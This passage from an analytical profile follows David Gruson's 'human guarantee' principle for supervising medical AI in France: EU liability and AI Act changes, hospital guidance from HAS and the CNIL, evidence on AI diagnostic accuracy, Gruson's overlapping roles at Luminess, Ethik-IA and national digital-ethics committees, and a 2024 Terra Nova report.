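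The provisions that Gruson expected in 2025 have also been delayed. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, so most hospitals will wait until 2028 for these provisions.

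The EU has narrowed the gap he found in product liability, where a producer could avoid paying for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. The 2024 product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The producer can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable, but must now show that this remained true for as long as it controlled the product, which for a diagnostic program includes the time the company keeps updating it.

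A patient harmed by a defect that nobody could have discovered, even later, may still get nothing, because the directive lets each country decide whether to abolish this defence. The EU also did not create the no-fault compensation scheme that Gruson wanted. He had identified a real problem, but others had seen it too. His working group noted in 2018 that EU institutions were already consulting on liability for such technology.

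### Hospitals and colleges

In France, the development closest to what the CCNE envisaged in 2018 is *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a guide that HAS and the CNIL issued as a working document on 16 February 2026. It is meant to help hospitals meet two criteria on AI that HAS added to its hospital certification from September 2025. The guide cites a survey by the FHF, Gruson's former employer, in which 65 per cent of 110 public hospitals and other health institutions were already using AI in routine work by July 2025.

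It covers any AI system that directly affects patient care, from fracture detection to software that drafts medical reports, whether or not the system counts as a medical device. Its scope is wider than that of article 17, which largely does not apply to general-purpose chatbots. Hospitals are expected to organise internal governance, write suitable contracts, check that a system fits local conditions before using it, train staff, inform patients, keep records of use and monitor performance. One chapter deals with automated decisions and human control.

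Renner and colleagues sort their advice into legal obligations, standard recommendations, optional advanced ones and habits to adopt in every case. Although they state that the guide creates no new obligations, an auditor or a court may use the standard recommendations as a reference. This is the "soft law" that Gruson preferred to detailed legislation, and it took more than seven years to appear.

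The guide confirms Uzan's concern about responsibility. No special liability regime exists for health professionals who use AI, so they remain entirely responsible for what they do with it, including how much autonomy they give it. If a hospital never organises collective review, that burden stays with the individual doctor.

There is little evidence about the colleges themselves. In the same interview about the AI Act, Gruson said that professionals had set up about a dozen human-guarantee schemes, in dental care, radiology, pathology, laboratory medicine, pharmacy and other fields. Ethik-IA had launched a quality label with a digital-health centre at AP-HP, and he expected the French standards body Afnor to adopt a standard that autumn. He gave no figures for meetings held, files reviewed or errors found under any of the schemes. His account is reason to believe that colleges have met,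 but it doesn't show whether they catch dangerous mistakes.

He did report one result, that the reviews had led professionals to adjust their own practices, an effect a small panel could plausibly have.

In 2018 Gruson had wanted one college for each hospital or local area, but the planned standard also changed this design. It provided for colleges set up by the designers of AI systems, with professionals and patients as members. A designer can gather cases from every hospital that uses its software, which makes rare errors much easier to find, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer that the college find few of them. Such a college needs members whom the designer cannot choose or dismiss on its own, and a sample of cases selected by someone other than the designer.

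### Would human supervision make care safer?

The human guarantee is now well enough known in French medicine that a sceptic has used it as the title of a novel. Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, an oncologist and specialist in medical AI, published his first novel, *La Garantie Humaine*, in 2026. It is set in a society that AI controls. His view that the human guarantee is not the solution is the headline of his interview in What's Up Doc, *« La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution »* (2026).

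Recent evidence makes that verdict hard to dismiss. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, a week before the interview. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft found that the AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

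With a gap that large, a human check can do harm. Suppose a doctor reviews the AI's diagnoses on the very hard cases, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The combined accuracy is 0.83(1 − *f*) + 0.17*c*, which is higher than the AI's alone only if 0.17*c* is greater than 0.83*f*. A doctor who corrects 30 per cent of the errors therefore lowers accuracy if they also overturn more than about 6 per cent of the correct answers. A doctor who always uses their own diagnosis brings accuracy down to 36 per cent.

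Gruson has a good reply to part of this. He never proposed that a doctor approve or veto every result. The second opinion in his scheme comes from a more specialised colleague, while Microsoft tested generalists. Simulated cases also leave out much of what he wanted people to watch for, such as software that drifts after installation, patients unlike those it learned from, and treatment that a patient would not have chosen. An AI that is right in 83 per cent of hard cases is wrong in about one in six, so somebody still has to find those errors and answer to the patient.

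The reply is weaker for the college as he described it. Its members were to compare the algorithm's handling of a case with what people would have done without it. If the software diagnoses much better than they do, the reviewers will be wrong more often than the software when the two disagree. The college would do better to judge each case by what doctors learned afterwards, from a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness. Waiting for the outcome and tracing patients who had gone elsewhere would be far more work than reading 20 or 30 files every few months.

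## Private-sector work and the national digital-ethics committee

Gruson had been working for seven weeks at a private company that handled health data when he discussed the bioethics bill with deputies in September 2019. He also joined a public committee on digital ethics that December. Throughout this period, he continued to campaign for the human guarantee through Ethik-IA.

### Jouve and Luminess

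Gruson directed the health programme at Jouve, a company that started as a printer in Mayenne, in western France, in 1903. It was renamed Luminess in 2022 and sold its printing business under Thibault Lanxade, who ran the group for six years until July 2023, according to a statement on a change of leadership (Luminess, 2023). It now uses software and human operators to process documents and data for banks, insurers, health institutions and public bodies, and had about 800 employees in France in 2023. At the 2019 hearing, whose transcript the Assemblée nationale published, Gruson stressed that Jouve was French-owned and had its data centres in France. He wanted France and Europe to keep the capacity to produce such technology themselves.

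In March 2022 the company announced that its health team was moving into PariSanté Campus, a Paris centre for digital-health companies, researchers and public agencies. Luminess (2022) described two products, one that digitised hospitals' administrative archives and patient files and another that handled admissions online. The company said it had become known for the admissions tool during the Covid-19 pandemic.

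A more ambitious programme, NUMIA, went beyond scanning. Gruson explained that August in his article for the journal *Annales des Mines* that Luminess would first digitise a university hospital's medical records. Its software would then recognise the text, interpret the doctors' ordinary language and do a first sorting of the data, in coordination with the hospital's electronic patient records. Each hospital would start with three specialties of its choice. The company built the prototype at the university hospital of Guadeloupe, where early discussions pointed to ear, nose and throat medicine, urology, neurology and sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

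The programme fit Gruson's 2018 argument to Parliament that patients were already suffering because France neglected its health data. It was also a business plan, and he wrote of moving gradually up the "value chain" of health data, from scanning paper to making the contents useful for research, care and new technology. Luminess also offered to help hospitals choose AI projects, set up an internal AI team, find funding and organise ethical supervision, which made the human guarantee part of a commercial service.

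Luminess called Ethik-IA a partner and an "ethical trusted third party", and relied on it to make the company's algorithms comply with the bioethics law. Together they developed an interface that let users supervise an algorithm at critical points. But the two organisations shared at least two senior people, Gruson and Ethik-IA's managing director, Judith Mehl. Mehl was a press contact for the 2022 announcement and by July 2023 was Luminess's director of engagement, communication and public affairs.

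The law also probably did not require a human guarantee for the two products in the announcement, so their supervision was most likely voluntary. Article 17 covers medical devices that professionals use for prevention, diagnosis or care, and software that scans archives or handles admissions would probably fall outside it.

Gruson read the law more broadly. He said in *Annales des Mines* that article 17 obliged all users and designers of health AI to inform patients beforehand and to have people supervise the system in real use. He acknowledged that article 17 did not contain the words "human guarantee", but pointed out that the government's explanatory memorandum and impact study did. He considered this normal because a law sets out practical duties and leaves the general ethical principle to accompanying documents.

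This is a fair answer about the missing words, but it doesn't adequately explain the missing duties. The memorandum explained the 2019 bill, but Parliament later removed the bill's clause on clinicians' involvement, and Gruson conceded that the final wording on supervision was less precise.

Gruson had a better example from HAS, the health authority. By his account, HAS added the human guarantee in October 2020 to the self-assessment form for makers seeking public insurance reimbursement for their AI medical devices. These companies have a strong financial reason to take the form seriously.

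In June 2020 France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly that includes employers, unions and associations, published a hearing with Gruson on the economics and governance of data. *David GRUSON (groupe Jouve)* (2020) lists his posts at both Jouve and Ethik-IA.

In 2019 he was also on the management committee of the health chair at Sciences Po and an associate professor at the Paris-Descartes medical faculty. A later Servir Alumni biography, written just after Parliament passed the bioethics law, describes him as a professor at the Sciences Po chair. He and Florent Parmentier had written a book on the legal, ethical and management questions that health data raise, which a deputy mentioned at the 2019 hearing.

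### The pilot committee for digital ethics

The public committee was the CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics. The Prime Minister had instructed the CCNE to set it up, and asked the new committee to produce first opinions on the ethics of digital technology and AI and to work out how France should organise debate on the subject in the long run. In its opinion 129, the CCNE had declined to take on digital ethics itself but had offered to help create a separate committee.

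Claude Kirchner, who had led the CCNE's working group with Gruson, became director of the new committee, which held its first full meeting on 4 December 2019. The committee was announced with about 30 members, and CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020) lists 27, including Gruson. Members included computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, and some came from the CCNE. The committee deliberately included people from companies, such as Jérôme Perrin, scientific director at Renault. The Prime Minister had referred three subjects to it: self-driving cars, chatbots and medical diagnosis with AI.

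The committee could take up a question on its own initiative or on request. It then formed a working group, which could include outside experts, to draft an opinion. The full committee met every month to debate the drafts. For narrower or more urgent matters, it could issue a statement or a short bulletin. It could also consult the public, as it did on chatbots from July to October 2020.

The pandemic tested the quicker procedure almost at once. The committee formed a working group at the start of the first lockdown, and by July 2020 it had published three bulletins, one on digital tools for mutual aid and for tracking people, one on disinformation, and one on telemedicine. At the request of two ministers, it also gave an opinion on the use of digital tools as the lockdown ended. Gruson later cited the dispute over tracking people's data during the pandemic as proof of the need to apply the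 human guarantee immediately.

Gruson's idea of a human guarantee was already in the committee's brief on diagnosis. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in December 2019 that the committee would discuss the tension between an algorithm's proposed decision and the human guarantee, how to make such algorithms transparent and explainable, and the risks people run when they do not follow an algorithm's advice. Gruson had the opposite worry, that doctors would follow the advice too readily.

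The two committees handled the subject jointly because it involved both bioethics and digital ethics. They adopted their opinion in November 2022, according to Hospitalia, a magazine for hospital managers, and published it the following January (CCNE and CNPEN, 2023). As a CNPEN member, Gruson could take part in its monthly debates, but his membership does not show that he helped write this opinion or agreed with all of it.

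### Three roles at once

From December 2019, Gruson was advocating a principle for supervising medical AI while working for a company that sold digital services to hospitals and sitting on a public committee that was examining the same principle. In September 2019 he had told the deputies about his company post without being asked, and said that he was speaking in a personal capacity. The CNPEN also named the post in his biography on its website, ahead of Ethik-IA.

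Other introductions left out his job at Jouve. When the committee first met, Le Quotidien du Médecin described him as the founder of Ethik-IA and a specialist in health law. *Éthique, numérique et intelligence artificielle* (Gruson and Kirchner, December 2019), an article for health-care managers, gave only his links with Sciences Po and Ethik-IA. Neither omission shows an intention to conceal the job, since newspapers often shorten titles and journal articles can take months to appear.

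In describing its procedure, the CNPEN explained how it chose subjects, formed working groups and debated drafts, and stated openly that some members came from business. The description contains no rule on declaring interests or withdrawing from a discussion, though the committee was organised on the model of the CCNE and may have had such rules elsewhere. For Gruson, the practical question would have been whether to take part when the committee discussed human supervision of medical software, since Luminess was offering hospitals this supervision with Ethik-IA as its partner.

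The permanent Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN) has since replaced the pilot committee. The government created it by decree on 23 May 2024 but took more than a year to name its members. Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025* (2025) lists twenty people, not including Gruson. Kirchner is the president. Only six of the twenty had been on the pilot committee in 2020. Most of Gruson's former colleagues did not continue either, so his absence alone does not suggest that anyone objected to him.

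The method of appointment also changed. Ministers, research bodies, courts and other institutions each put forward or appointed one member, and the decree reserves one seat for someone who knows business, industry and the world of work. The members are unpaid and, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), independent of the institutions that chose them. The health minister chose Brigitte Séroussi, a professor of medical informatics who had already worked with Gruson on official guidance.

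### Guidance for developers, and the Terra Nova report

That guidance came from the health ministry's delegation for digital health, where Séroussi headed the ethics unit. In April 2022 the delegation published recommendations on "ethics by design", meaning that developers should address ethical questions while building an AI system, not after finishing it. ActuIA's *NDS publishes its recommendations for an ethics of AI “by design”* attributes the document to a working group that Gruson led, and identifies him as director of the Luminess health programme. Leading the group gave him a more direct role in official policy than his seat on the CNPEN did. He led it under his company title, while working for a company in the sector that the state was advising.

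Gruson's part in a later guide to the ethics of AI is less certain. The Agence du numérique en santé, the national digital-health agency, issued the guide in 2025. Derriennic's *Newsletter E-Santé* (2025), from a law firm, discussed it in June. Hospitalia covered it on 31 August and tagged the article with Gruson's name and a misspelling of Kirchner's. The tags suggest some connection with the two men, perhaps through their earlier work, but they do not establish that Gruson was an author.

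Gruson set out his later views most fully in a July 2024 report written with Mélanie Heard, head of health policy at the think tank Terra Nova. They wrote that AI was spreading quickly through radiology, cancer care and other fields, but that the government's digital-health policy since 2017 had largely ignored it as a way to improve prevention and access to care. They cited a 2021 study by the consultancy PwC that ranked France fourth among the 27 EU countries for publications on health AI but sixteenth for patent applications. They feared that a dominant private platform, a "Netflix of health AI", was only months away, that patients who could pay would benefit first, and that France would lose control of part of its health system.

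Their ten proposals would require much more of the state than the two additions to the law that Gruson wanted in 2018. Under the proposals, the 2025 social-security budget would include a way to pay for AI, with separate treatment for software that supports administration, medical organisation and public health. About ten pilot areas would use AI in organised courses of care from January 2025, under medical supervision. The state would also fund training, encourage French and European platforms through a call for projects, and set up an observatory to measure what AI costs and achieves.

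Several proposals would make the human guarantee routine. Hospitals and local networks of health professionals would set up human-guarantee colleges or similar bodies, and the state would count this in their quality indicators. The state would also support software that records human checks for a regulator to audit, and pay doctors for the time they spend designing methods of supervision. Paying doctors would address a practical weakness in the original plan, because even a college that meets every few months needs staff the hospital can spare. The records would help too, but they would not show how carefully a doctor looked at a result before approving it.

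Heard and Gruson thought the debate over principles was over and the remaining problem was scale. They wrote that French and European law already required supervision by health professionals and patients' representatives. That overstates the law, because patients' representatives were given this role by Gruson's college, not by article 17 or the AI Act. Heard and Gruson were more cautious about the state of practice, noting that methods of human control varied widely from place to place.

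Gruson signed the report only as founder of Ethik-IA, although he had still held the Luminess post in August 2022. He may have left the company in the meantime, or he may have used the title that best suited the subject. His employment in 2026 is therefore uncertain, and "founder of Ethik-IA" is the safest description of him.

The report's first proposal was a strategic council for AI in health, and the government has since set up a similar body. Heard and Gruson wanted AI companies to sit on the council with public authorities, patients and health professionals. Teston (2026) reported in *IA en santé* that the health ministry's new advisory committee first met on 18 November 2026. It includes representatives of hospitals, community health professionals and patients, and the FHF, Gruson's former employer, has a seat. Its task is to identify the most useful applications, point out risky practices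 and organise the monitoring of AI systems already in use. Companies can contribute to the preparatory work, but the ministry has kept them off the committee to prevent conflicts of interest.
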